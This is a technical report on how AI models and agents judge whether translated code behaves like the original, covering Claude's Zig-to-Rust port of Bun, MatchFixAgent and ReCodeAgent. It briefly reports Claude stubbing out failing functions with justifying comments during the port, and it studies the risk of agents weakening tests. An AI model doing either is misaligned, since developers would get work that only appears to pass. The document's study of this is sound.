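Sun and colleagues gave the same hard pairs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On the 72 pairs that step-by-step reasoning hadn't corrected for o4-mini, the results were:

| Which model matched the label | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 |
| Only Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 |
| Only Gemini 3 Flash | 12 |
| Neither | 24 |

Opus matched 36 labels and Gemini 31. o4-mini's reasoning had failed on 14 of the 17 pairs that only Opus got right, and it had lacked knowledge on 6 of the 12 that only Gemini got right. Sun and colleagues suggest giving the two models different parts of the work, but there are too few pairs here to decide how to divide it.

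The results don't measure either model's general accuracy, because Sun and colleagues chose the pairs because o4-mini had failed on them. The 72 pairs also include the 17 with disputed labels, where a model that matches the label is probably wrong. Some of the 24 shared "misses" may therefore be correct answers.

Better models don't necessarily reduce both kinds of error equally. Mondal's *QuantumSemEval* tested thirteen models on 260 pairs of quantum programs, half of them equivalent. The models detected non-equivalence reliably but had much more trouble recognising equivalence, as GPT-5.1 did with different solutions in CETBench.

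Developers have since replaced o4-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger models, so the best models of December 2026 probably have lower error rates than those above. It is hard to estimate how much lower without running the same pairs again. The kinds of mistake are more likely to carry over to newer models, since Opus and Gemini still made some of the same mistakes as o4-mini.

### Small changes that models misjudge

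Mutation testing, a way of checking a test suite, produces many pairs of programs that differ in only one place. A tool makes a small change to a program, creating a "mutant", and runs the tests to see whether any fail. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can catch them. Finding these equivalent mutants means judging whether two nearly identical programs behave the same.

*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026) tested models on 1,650 such pairs in Java and 544 in C. Its chat models are much older than the study and include GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Judging from its precision and recall, GPT-4 accepted only about 9% of the equivalent Java pairs and 5% of the equivalent C pairs. It rejected the rest even though the programs were almost identical, so one visible change can outweigh a model's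 tendency to accept similar programs.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the C programs varied with the type of change. It judged 47% of pairs correctly when a comparison operator had been replaced, 30% when a `++` or `--` had been inserted, and 18% when an absolute-value operation had been inserted. Most of its errors were probably equivalent pairs that it called different, because 83% of the C pairs were equivalent.

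Smaller models that Shu and colleagues had trained for this task did far better, with 91–95% correct on the three commonest changes in Java. The researchers sorted 129 wrong verdicts by cause, apparently from these trained models and not from the chat models. The examples for earlier conditions and equal formulas are illustrations:

| What the model got wrong | Errors | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
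| Side effects, mainly of `++` and `--` | 37 | `(int)fdist` to `(int)--fdist` |
| Comparisons that partly overlap | 33 | `>=` to `==` |
| A condition set earlier in the function | 32 | `n != 0` to `n > 0`, where `n` can't be negative |
| Different formulas with the same value | 19 | `a * b + a` to `a * (b + 1)` |
| Opposite comparisons | 4 | `>=` to `<` |
| Mirrored comparisons | 4 | `>=` to `<=` |

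The `>=` example comes from aircraft collision-avoidance code. The original checks that the vertical separation is at least a minimum, while the mutant checks that it equals that minimum. The model labeled them equivalent, although any larger separation can change the result.

The first example comes from a function that calculates a vehicle's speed and distance. The original converts `fdist` to a whole number and returns it as the distance. The mutant subtracts 1 first, so 5.2 gives 4 instead of 5. The model accepted this pair too. Shu and colleagues attribute the error to the permanent change in `fdist`, but the function never uses that variable again. The outputs differ because `--fdist` passes on the reduced value. With `fdist--`, which passes on the old value and subtracts afterwards, the two programs would have been equivalent. Python has neither operator, so a translation from C has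 to put the subtraction on its own line, before the assignment for `--fdist` and after it for `fdist--`.

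## Differences that look the same in both languages

A translation can follow its source line by line and still behave differently, because a line that looks the same may do something else in the new language. Several well-documented examples come from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from Zig to Rust in May 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he did it and describes four of the resulting bugs.

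The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. In Zig, as in C, programmers must free memory themselves, and Sumner hoped Rust would prevent many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. The port took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

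He asked for Rust that looks as if a tool had converted it from Zig, with the same structure and nearly the same names. This makes the two versions easy to compare. But models tend to accept pairs that look alike, as o4-mini did on PolyHuman, so the close resemblance can also lead them to miss a difference.

### How Claude reviewed the code

One Claude wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked only for faults in it, and another applied the fixes. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, so they couldn't see the writer's reasoning. Sumner compares this with human teams, where people who want to merge their own code may be too easy on it.

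Sumner illustrates the method with a fault that a reviewer caught. The Rust code asked libuv, a C library for input and output, to close a pipe. libuv keeps a pointer to the pipe and uses it again shortly afterwards to finish closing it. But the code freed the pipe as soon as the surrounding block ended, so libuv would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled, and nothing in it indicated when libuv would finish, so the reviewer had to know how libuv works.

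It isn't clear how much of the original the reviewers saw. In a trial run on three files, they compared each Rust file with its Zig source. But the caption to the libuv example describes a reviewer that receives only the diff (the changed lines) and an instruction to assume the code is wrong. A reviewer that sees only the Rust code can find a memory error but can't notice that a limit was higher in the Zig source.

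### What the tests found

Bun's test suite is in TypeScript and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could check both versions. When the suite first ran on the translated version on Bun's build servers, 972 of its roughly 4,170 test files failed, although reviewers had already read every line of the code. One fault can break many files, so 972 isn't a count of bugs, but the reviewers had clearly missed some.

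Two days later, only 23 files still failed. When Sumner merged the port on 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms (macOS, Linux and Windows, each on two types of processor). He gives totals for three of them, where an assertion is a single check within a test:

| Platform | Tests | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 13 (Linux) | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS 14 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows 2019 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

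Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were running. Even so, by 8 July he knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. He attributes most of them to code that is "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different". Simplified code for the four he documents is below.

### A check that disappears from release builds

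The Zig version contained a line like this:

```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected_index);
```

Claude translated it as:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected_index);
```

Both lines add a file to a graph and check that it received the expected index. Bun's development server uses the graph to update a web page when a developer edits its code. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the Zig version made the call inside the brackets in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, which the compiler expands into other code, and in a release build nothing inside its brackets runs. The release build therefore skipped the call to `insert_stale` as well as the check, which broke live updates in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages.

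To catch this, a reader had to know that release builds drop the whole expression, and also notice that `insert_stale` changes the graph. If the function had only looked something up, dropping it would have been harmless. A test that edited a React page and checked for the update could have exposed the fault, but only on a release build, because debug builds worked. Making the call on its own line, and then checking the result, keeps it in every build:

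```rust
let index = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(index == expected_index);
```

The mistake probably came from the project's porting guide, a set of rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, by the GitHub user michaellady (2026), reproduces the guide and several internal audits. AI agents did much of the research for its commentary, so only the reproduced documents are useful as evidence. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, quotes some of the guide's rules in the same words, which is evidence that the copy is accurate.

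The guide gives `debug_assert!(x)` as the Rust equivalent of `bun.assert(x)`, Bun's own assertion function. A Claude instance that followed the guide would have written the faulty line. The reviewers in the trial run also had to check that the code followed the guide, and a reviewer who checked only that would have accepted the line.

### A conversion that fails on an odd number of bytes

UTF-16 is a text encoding that stores characters in units of two bytes. To read such text, Bun has to treat a list of bytes as a list of 16-bit numbers:

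```zig
const units = reinterpretSlice(u16, bytes);
```

```rust
let units: &[u16] = bytemuck::cast_slice(bytes);
```

The two calls give the same result for an even number of bytes. If the number is odd, Bun's Zig helper ignores the last byte, but `cast_slice`, from the Rust library bytemuck, panics. Take a file containing the five bytes `FF FE 41 00 42`. The first two mark the text as UTF-16, the next two encode the letter A, and the last is half a character. Reading this file as text returned "A" in the Zig version but stopped the whole process in the Rust version.

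Neither line shows what happens to leftover bytes, so a reader had to open the Zig helper and know, or look up, what the Rust library does. Testing with the five-byte file would have exposed the difference. Such files belong among the permitted inputs even though they aren't valid UTF-16, because an interrupted download can easily produce one, and one bad file shouldn't stop a server. The team restored the old behaviour by rounding the length down to an even number before the conversion.

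### A placeholder that lowered a limit

Bun keeps long filenames in a shared list. When the list is full, it puts further names in overflow blocks, each of which held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The port contained this constant instead:

```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

A comment above it described the value as a stand-in until a later phase of the port supplied the real one. Nobody replaced it, and the maximum number of names fell from about 8.4 million to 270,272. These figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable overflow blocks:

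**8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752**

**8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272**

Some real projects reached the lower limit, which exposed an old bug. At the limit, Bun tried to use one overflow block too many and wrote past the end of an array. The Zig code had the same bug, but a project would have needed 8.4 million names to trigger it.

The bug also had different effects in the two versions. On macOS and Linux, Sumner's team had compiled the Zig version without bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside an array. Rust keeps these checks in release builds, so the new version panicked where the old one would have silently overwritten other memory. The panic is probably the better outcome, but at the old limit users would rarely, if ever, have run into either problem.

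Someone could have caught this regression by searching the finished code for placeholders, since the comment marked the number as temporary, or by comparing the constant with the Zig original. A test that added 270,273 names would also have exposed it. A smaller test would shrink the lists and blocks in both versions by the same proportion and then fill them, but it would work only if it took the block size from the real code.

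Earlier in the port, Claude had stubbed out functions that didn't compile and written long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment. The behaviour stopped within hours, but at least this one placeholder still reached users.

### Colour markers that changed the text around them

Bun's `pretty` function prints coloured text. It replaces markers such as `<r>` with the control codes that set colours in a terminal:

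```zig
Output.pretty("<r>{f}<r>", .{hyperlink});
```

```rust
Output::pretty(format_args!("<r>{}<r>", hyperlink));
```

In Zig, the compiler replaces the markers in the format string before the program runs, when the link is still only a placeholder. The Rust function searches the finished text, including the link, for markers.

The command `bun update -i` prints package names as clickable links. The control code that ends each link finishes with a backslash, which comes directly before the closing `<r>` in the finished text. The function that looks for markers consumed the backslash and no longer recognised `<r>` as a marker, so it printed the letter r, and the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

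To find the fault, a reader had to know when each version replaces the markers, which depends on how `pretty` is defined, not on the line that calls it. They also had to notice that an argument could contain something that affects a marker. A short test would have found the fault by printing an argument that contains the text `<r>` and checking that it comes out unchanged. The existing tests could compare thousands of ordinary messages without finding it.

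The porting guide recommends `format_args!` for functions that take a format string and arguments, so this line also followed the guide. The team fixed the bug by turning `pretty` into a macro, which can process the format string at compile time, before the program inserts the link.

### The same causes in other languages

None of these causes is specific to Zig and Rust. `len` in the character-counting pair is another case of one spelling with two meanings, and the other causes are just as common:

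| Cause | Example | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Same spelling, different meaning | `-7 % 3` is 2 in Python and −1 in Java | negative numbers |
| Different library behaviour | splitting "a,b," at the commas gives four parts in Python and two in Java | empty fields at the end |
| Different build or run settings | `assert` runs by default in Python but not in Java | the settings that users have |
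| Different time of evaluation | Python creates a default argument once, JavaScript creates it again at each call | two calls in a row |
| Limits that only large inputs reach | a Java `long` is exact up to 2^63 − 1, a JavaScript number only up to 2^53 | very large ID numbers |

A strong model could probably explain every difference in this table if asked, but it has to apply the right one at an ordinary-looking line among half a million others. A list of known differences between the two languages helps. Bun's porting guide includes many, such as the fact that a Zig loop over two lists requires them to have the same length, while Rust's `zip` silently stops at the end of the shorter one. But the guide also contained the mistakes behind two of the regressions. If every writer and reviewer works from the same list, a mistake in it can spread through the whole program without anyone objecting.

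### When the difference is in another function

A line can also become wrong because the function it calls has changed. An audit of the port, reproduced by michaellady, lists 26 differences between the Zig and Rust versions and rates four as high risk, 11 as medium and 11 as low.

Two of the high-risk differences involve reference counting, in which a program tracks how many of its parts are using an object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. In Zig, `toJS` passes the caller's reference to JavaScript. In Rust, `to_js` adds a new reference, and the caller still holds its own. A return statement copied exactly from Zig therefore leaves the count one too high, and the program never frees the object. According to the audit, this happened when a program started another process with a pipe for its input and then read the `stdin` property. A server that started many processes could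 eventually run out of file handles, which the operating system limits.

Another high-risk difference is whether a function can actually return an error. The Zig function that converts UTF-16 text to UTF-8 has a signature that allows an error, but its body never returns one. Callers could therefore safely write `catch unreachable`, which marks the error as impossible. The guide translates this as `.expect("unreachable")`, which panics if there is an error. But the Rust version does return an error when the text doesn't fit in the space provided, so about ten places that handle Windows file paths could panic or silently lose the path. Comparing the calling lines wouldn't reveal this, because each is a faithful translation.

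The audit found no test in Bun's test suite for 10 of the 15 differences it rated high or medium. For two of the other five, tests existed but didn't include the very long or unusual Windows paths that mattered.

The audit includes a second case of a call inside `debug_assert!`. The release build skips a system call that only checks a setting, and the audit rates the difference low risk because users wouldn't notice it. That rating seems right for this line, but another call skipped the same way broke live updates, so a team that finds one such line should search for all the others, even if the first is harmless.

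Some differences don't even appear in the source code of the functions involved. A second audit in the same collection looked for places where Rust's compiler could make an assumption that Zig's doesn't. This function is a simplified version of one that it found:

```rust
fn wait_for(&mut self, done: &mut bool) {
    while !*done {
        self.tick();
    }
}
```

The function is supposed to loop, doing other work, until something sets `done` to true. In Rust, `&mut bool` guarantees that nothing else will change the value while the function is using it. The compiler can therefore read `done` only once, and in the release build it did, which made the loop infinite. A Zig pointer has no such guarantee, so the same loop reads `done` on every iteration.

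The audit began with 277 places that matched a suspicious pattern. After reviewers had dismissed most of them, 73 remained, and the auditors examined the compiled code where they could:

| Result | Places |
|---|---|
| The compiled code was faulty | 23 |
| The compiled code worked, but a compiler change could break it | 46 |
| No compiled code to examine (Windows only) | 4 |

Reading the code narrowed the search but couldn't establish which places already misbehaved. This gives a judge a reason to test the optimised program that users will run, since a debug build might reload the value each time and pass.

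Both audits are working lists with recommended fixes, so they don't show how many of these faults reached users.

### How good the reviewers were

Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one per 28,000 lines, which is low for a complete rewrite in 11 days. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. But these figures measure the whole process, including the tests and Sumner's own checks, not the reviewers' accuracy.

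The reviewers' miss rate is the share of existing faults they overlooked. Sumner writes that they caught "many" bugs but gives no number, and nobody knows how many faults remain. If they caught 1,900 faults and missed 100, the miss rate was 5%. If they caught 100 and missed 100, it was 50%, and the later tests caught a much larger share of the faults. He also didn't publish how often the reviewers objected to correct code.

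Sumner checked the reviewers by confirming that they caught real discrepancies and by reading much of the code himself. These checks could show that the reviewers were useful, but could not reveal a fault that both he and they missed. He could have estimated the miss rate by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the reviewers found. The estimate would hold only for similar faults, so the planted ones should include cases like the four above.

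The reviewers were also the same model as the writer. Separate contexts keep the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but a second copy won't help much if the model lacks information about how a library treats an unusual byte. Gergely argues that the method depends on an engineer who knows the code very well and on an extremely robust test suite. Few projects have over a million assertions that can run unchanged on the new version.

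All the figures for the port come from Sumner, who has a stake in its success as Bun's creator and an Anthropic employee. His openness about the regressions makes the account more useful, but he chose which four of the 19 to explain, and they may not be typical.

The number of regressions may also have grown. Sumner counted the 19 by 8 July 2026, when the Rust version was still a preview for most users, though Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been running on it since 17 June. Bun has since released it as version 1.4, with over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. On 4 September, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 202. Neither total separates mistakes made in the port from older bugs and other problems, so the number of regressions found since July is unknown. Testing for each reported bug in version 1.3.14, the last Zig version, would help to separate them,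 because a bug that also occurs there didn't come from the port.

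## Judging with an agent that divides the analysis and runs tests

In the Bun port, copies of Claude reviewed the code by reading it, and an existing test suite later exposed faults they had missed. MatchFixAgent, which rejected the character-counting pair, both reads the code and runs tests. It is the best-documented agent for judging translations. Ibrahimzada and colleagues released it in September 2025 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

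MatchFixAgent judges one translation pair at a time. It receives the two functions and both complete projects, so it can compile and run the code. It first compares the functions by reading them, in six analyses. A coding agent then writes and runs tests in both languages and tries to repair the translation if it finds a difference. A last agent reads all the results and gives the verdict. If the process takes more than 1,000 seconds, the pair gets no verdict. The main experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, as the model and Claude Code as the coding agent.

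### The six analyses

Each analysis is a separate request to the model. The prompt contains both functions, a general definition of equivalence and a definition for one aspect of the code. The six requests run in parallel, so no analysis can use another's answer. Each returns a verdict on its own aspect with an explanation, and some add further material:

| Analysis | What it compares | What it may add |
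|---|---|---|
| Control flow | branches, the order of conditions, when loops end | |
| Data flow | where each variable gets its value and where the code uses it | |
| Inputs and outputs | accepted inputs, results, side effects, edge cases, speed | an input that should expose the difference |
| Library calls | similar library functions in the two languages | a suggested fix |
| Errors | how each version detects, reports and recovers from errors | suggested error handling |
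| Specifications | what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result | a counterexample and a specification that reconciles the two versions |

The first two analyses also receive a description of each function's structure. For control flow, this is a graph whose nodes are pieces of code and whose edges show which piece can run next. For data flow, it is a list of paths from where a variable gets its value to where that value is used. An ordinary program produces both with Tree-sitter, a parser that supports more than 165 languages. Adding a language to MatchFixAgent takes about 280 lines of code. MatchFixAgent has 1,650 lines and handles six languages, while Oxidizer has 19,052 and translates only Go into Rust.

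The data-flow description is deliberately simple. For example, it doesn't track whether two variables refer to the same object. If the original changes a shared list and the translation changes a copy, the paths may look identical.

The errors analysis can also miss differences, because it treats two functions as equivalent in error handling if neither handles errors explicitly. Such functions can still raise errors. For example, reading the sixth item of a three-item list raises an exception in Python but returns `undefined` in JavaScript. Another analysis or a test has to catch that difference.

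### From the analyses to a verdict

The test agent receives the two functions, the locations of their files, the definition of equivalence and the six reports. It can read and write files, run commands and search the web. It writes a test for the original and a matching one for the translation, runs both and compares the results. If they differ, it tries to repair the translation and tests it again. It returns its own verdict, an explanation, the tests and any patch.

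In their conference slides, Ibrahimzada and colleagues show this for the edit-distance pair from go-edlib. The function subtracts the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in both strings in the same order, from the length of each string and adds the results. The Go version counts code points, but the Rust version counted bytes. The agent tried the strings "👍a" and "a", which have one character in common:

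**Go: (2 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 1**

**Rust: (5 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 4**

The Rust version measured the first string's length as 5 because the emoji takes four bytes, and the agent fixed it the same way it had fixed the character-counting function.

The reports can also help repair a translation. One function in the Java library commons-validator uses the constant `DateFormat.SHORT`. Its Python translation used `datetime.date.SHORT`, which doesn't exist. The library analysis identified this error, and the test agent replaced the nonexistent constant with 3, the value of the Java constant.

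Ibrahimzada and colleagues compared repairs on 265 faulty translations. MatchFixAgent repaired 134 (50.6%), and the older tools repaired 49. For most projects, a repair counted only if the project's own failing tests then passed, so the agent couldn't succeed by writing easy tests. The researchers checked the Java-to-Python patches by hand because the older tool's test system often couldn't validate them.

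The last agent receives the six reports and the results of the tests and repair. It checks their claims, then returns the final verdict and a short summary. Unlike the reviewers in the Bun port, it sees the earlier agent's conclusion and explanation, so it may repeat a mistake. A developer can still rerun the tests that MatchFixAgent saves.

### A shortcut that misses a changed comparison

The control-flow analysis doesn't always ask the model. It first calculates how similar the two graphs are, and if the score is 0.7 or more, it returns "equivalent" at once:

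**similarity = 0.5 × J(nodes) + 0.5 × J(edges)**

J is the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Before the comparison, the program replaces each node with its type, such as a condition, loop or return, and each edge with the kind of jump it represents and the types of the nodes at its two ends.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues illustrate the graphs with a Python function that returns the larger of two numbers:

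```python
def max(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    else:
        return b
```

Suppose a JavaScript translation gets the comparison the wrong way round:

```javascript
function max(a, b) {
    if (a < b) {
        return a;
    } else {
        return b;
    }
}
```

For 2 and 5, the original returns 5 and the translation returns 2. But both graphs contain the same four types of node (parameters, entry, condition and return) and the same four types of edge:

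| Edge | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| parameters → entry | yes | yes |
| entry → condition | yes | yes |
| condition → return, if true | yes | yes |
| condition → return, if false | yes | yes |

The score is therefore 0.5 × 4/4 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1, and the analysis returns "equivalent". The score can't distinguish this harmful change from a harmless one. A translation with `>=` would also score 1, but it would be correct because it doesn't matter which of two equal numbers the function returns.

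This assumes that the program discards the text of the condition when it classifies an edge, as the paper's description implies. If it kept the text, the last two edges would differ. The graphs would then share two of six edges, and the score would be 0.67, just low enough for the analysis to call the model. But a slightly longer function with one more shared type of edge would share three of seven, score 0.71, and pass anyway.

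The score also ignores how often each type occurs. For example, this function has three conditions in a row:

```python
def fee(age, member, amount):
    if age < 18:
        return 0
    if member:
        return 5
    if amount > 100:
        return 8
    return 10
```

If a translation leaves out the member discount, two conditions remain, and the graph still contains every type of node and edge it had before. The score is therefore 1 again, even though missing branches are one of the faults this analysis is supposed to find.

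The data-flow analysis has a similar shortcut, also with a threshold of 0.7. *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation* (Ibrahimzada, 2026) gives the full procedure, which matches each variable's path with the most similar path in the other function, averages the scores, and repeats this in the other direction. Changing `>` to `<` leaves all the paths in `max` unchanged, so this analysis would also return "equivalent". The other four analyses always query the model, which can read the comparison itself.

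### How often the analyses notice a difference

Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs with each of three thresholds and compared every analysis with the final verdict. The first three columns of figures give the share of pairs with a final verdict of "not equivalent" that the analysis had called equivalent. The last column gives the opposite disagreement, the share of pairs with a final verdict of "equivalent" that the analysis had called different:

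| Analysis | Missed, threshold 0.5 | Missed, threshold 0.7 | Missed, threshold 0.9 | Opposite disagreement, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 80.3% | 65.7% | 57.3% | 6.9% |
| Data flow | 82.3% | 76.7% | 73.2% | 3.4% |
| Inputs and outputs | 47.4% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 4.7% |
| Library calls | 71.4% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 1.2% |
| Errors | 64.0% | 63.6% | 64.1% | 6.0% |
| Specifications | 48.6% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 6.2% |
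| Average | 65.7% | 62.2% | 60.2% | 4.7% |

At 0.7, the analyses returned "equivalent" for an average of 62% of the pairs that the whole system rejected. This isn't an error rate, because each analysis considers only one aspect. For example, the two edit-distance functions have the same control flow, so the control-flow analysis is right to return "equivalent" even though the pair is faulty. The final verdict can also be wrong, and it isn't an independent standard because the last two agents had read the reports.

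The system rejected about 31% of the pairs overall. It rejected 78% of the pairs that a typical analysis reported as different, and 22% of those reported as equivalent. A single report of a difference is therefore strong evidence of a fault, but a single report of equivalence only slightly lowers the chance of one.

The threshold doesn't affect the four analyses without a shortcut, so their figures varied between thresholds only by chance, by at most 2.6 percentage points. The control-flow figure fell by 23 points as the threshold rose, so the shortcut was clearly missing differences that the model would have reported.

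Ibrahimzada and colleagues chose 0.7 because the improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 was larger than the improvement from 0.7 to 0.9. They argue that a higher threshold means more requests to the model and that the later agents can correct a mistake in one analysis. But by their own cost figures, the shortcuts save less than a cent per pair. At 0.7, they skip about 25% of the control-flow requests, which cost about half a cent each, and about 35% of the data-flow requests, which cost about one cent each. They save almost no time either, because the other four analyses are running anyway. Most teams would do better to remove the shortcuts.

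### Time and cost

On average, MatchFixAgent took 309 seconds and cost $1.22 per pair, or about $2,710 for the whole experiment. At that rate, judging 5,000 functions would cost about $6,100 and take nearly 18 days one at a time, or about nine hours with 50 copies running at once.

The test agent takes most of the time, averaging 287 seconds. The last agent averaged 35 seconds, and each reading analysis took between three and nine. These averages add up to slightly more than the overall figure. Ibrahimzada and colleagues suggest letting the agent judge related functions together, because it currently has to explore the project again for every pair. They also suggest using a cheaper model for very simple functions, such as those that only return a stored value.

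The cost breakdown adds up to only $0.24 per pair, a fifth of the reported average of $1.22. It probably leaves out text that Claude Code had stored and reused, because it lists only 166 input tokens (short pieces of text) for the test agent, too few to hold even the two functions and six reports. A team planning a budget should use the $1.22 average.

The same problem affects the comparison with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a model with downloadable weights. Ibrahimzada and colleagues report that it was 23.8 times cheaper than Claude on average. Their cost breakdown shows savings of that size for the reading analyses, but it lists about 18 cents for the test agent with either model. If Claude's 18 cents excludes the cost of reused text, the real saving is somewhere between none and the reported 23.8 times.

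### Removing the six analyses

To see whether the reports help, Ibrahimzada and colleagues removed them from the prompts of the test agent and the last agent. They used 1,091 pairs for which MatchFixAgent had agreed with the earlier verdict, which came from an older tool or a benchmark's tests. Of these, 862 were labelled equivalent and 229 not equivalent. Without the reports, agreement fell from 100% to 60.3%. Claude Code working alone did only slightly worse, at 57.7%.

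The drop is large, but the comparison favours the full system, which scored 100% only because the researchers had selected pairs on which it agreed. Models' answers vary between runs, so a second run of the full system would probably have scored below 100% too. Without that second run, it isn't clear how much of the drop came from removing the reports.

The score of 60.3% is also surprisingly low, since a judge that called every pair equivalent would have scored 79%. The agent without reports missed the agreed verdict on about 433 pairs, and it can have wrongly called a pair equivalent in at most 229 of those cases. So on at least 204 pairs labelled equivalent, it either answered "not equivalent" or gave no answer. The reports may therefore have helped more by preventing false alarms than by finding faults, but the published results don't separate false alarms from missed faults.

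The reports also cut the test agent's time from 61.3 hours to 56.7, or about 15 seconds per pair. They cost about four cents a pair, so they seem worth including even if their real effect on accuracy is much smaller than 39.7 points. A newer model might need them less, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well over a year old when the paper appeared at ICML.

### Translating and validating in one workflow

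MatchFixAgent judges existing translations, whereas *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates a whole project and checks its own work. The system, released in April 2026, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four agents. The first studies the source project and looks for matching libraries. The second lists every function and plans the order of work. The third translates the code and its tests, and the fourth, the validator, checks the result.

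The validator runs the translated tests and records which functions fail and why. It then writes tests in both languages for each function on the planner's list that no test has run, and checks whether the results match. The translator uses the validator's report to make repairs. The cycle ends when every test passes, which effectively counts as the validator accepting the project, or after five rounds.

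A separate validator reduces the risk that an agent will weaken a test to make its own code pass. But the translator still translates the developers' tests, and could weaken them while doing so. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found little sign of this. Of 1,484 translated tests, 1,473 had as many assertions as the originals, and all 1,891 assertions that compared a result with an expected value kept that value. Two people also checked a sample of 174 tests, after a first pass by two newer Claude models, and judged 88% of the translations accurate.

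The researchers evaluated ReCodeAgent on 118 projects. They used versions of the developers' tests that people had already checked, and kept them hidden until the system had finished:

| Translation | Projects | Developers' tests passed | Validator's new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Rust | 6 | 229 of 229 | 609 of 609 |
| Python to JavaScript | 8 | 74 of 74 | 306 of 306 |
| Java to Python | 4 | 1,078 of 1,181 | 786 of 789 |
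| C to Rust | 100 | 441 of 623 | 1,928 of 1,938 |

Overall, the translations passed 86.5% of the developers' tests, compared with 25.7% for earlier systems. Some of the failures weren't caused by errors in ReCodeAgent's translations. For example, 57 Java-to-Python failures came from one project, commons-csv, where the researchers found mistakes in tests that had been assumed correct.

The translations did better on the validator's own tests than on the developers' tests, especially for C. They passed 99.5% of the validator's tests but only 71% of the developers'. Part of the gap comes from 137 developers' tests that never ran, mostly because the code didn't compile. The translations passed 91% of the developers' tests that did run. A high score on the validator's tests is also unsurprising, because the system keeps repairing the code until those tests pass. Two people examined 502 of the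 new tests and found that only 71% correctly tested code that no earlier test had run.

Another weakness is that the validator writes new tests only for functions that no existing test runs. The character-counting function already had a test with ASCII text, so the validator wouldn't write another. MatchFixAgent found the fault because it looks for differences in every function, including those that tests already run.

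A test can also run a function without checking the result properly. ReCodeAgent's translation of nameparts, a Go library that splits people's names into parts, passed all 26 of the developers' tests. But when the researchers compared the outputs of 15 individual functions with the originals, one failed. Their example is the function `Parse` with the input "I am a Popsicle". The developers' test checks only that the function doesn't crash, while the stricter comparison also checks the full name it returns, which was wrong.

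The validator still improved the translations. Removing it cut the pass rate on the developers' tests by 30.3 percentage points, compared with 22.7 for removing the agent that studies the project and 25.3 for removing the planner. The drop measures how much the validator's feedback helps the translator, not how often the validator accepts faulty code.

On average, ReCodeAgent took 57 minutes and cost $15.30 to translate and validate a project, or about 39 cents per function. MatchFixAgent cost three times as much per function, even though it only judges and repairs translations. The difference makes sense because ReCodeAgent can test many functions in one run, while MatchFixAgent starts a new investigation for each.

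## How often an agent's verdicts are wrong

Ibrahimzada and colleagues tested MatchFixAgent's reliability by comparing its verdicts on 2,219 translation pairs with those of earlier systems, then checking some of the pairs by hand. The pairs come from 24 open-source projects with over 900,000 lines of code and cover six language combinations: Go, C, Java and Python into Rust; Java into Python; and Python into JavaScript. The main results are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

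### How the earlier systems reach a verdict

The earlier verdicts come from three translation tools and one benchmark, all of which depend on tests. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2024) explains how one tool, Oxidizer, checks Rust translations of Go code. Oxidizer runs the Go project's unit tests and records each function's inputs and outputs. It gives the Rust function the same inputs and compares the outputs. It also replaces any functions that the Rust function calls with stand-ins, so that their bugs don't affect the result.

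*AlphaTrans* (Ibrahimzada, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents a Java-to-Python translation tool that replaces one Java method with its Python translation and runs the original Java tests that use it. This requires GraalVM, a system that can run both languages in one program and pass values between them. In the ten projects the tool translated, the tests never reached 43% of the methods, and GraalVM couldn't run another 16%.

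Skel translates Python into JavaScript and runs converted versions of the Python tests. *Program Skeletons for Automated Program Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines equivalence as the same behaviour on tests the user supplies, and claims no guarantee for other inputs.

The benchmark, *RustRepoTrans* (2024), has 375 tasks, each with unit tests and a human-checked Rust translation. Ibrahimzada and colleagues used 344 pairs from it. More than half of these failed the tests, so the pairs presumably include translations written by models.

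None of these verdicts is ground truth. A pass covers only the tested inputs, and a failure may come from a broken build or an error in converting values between languages.

### How often the two verdicts agree

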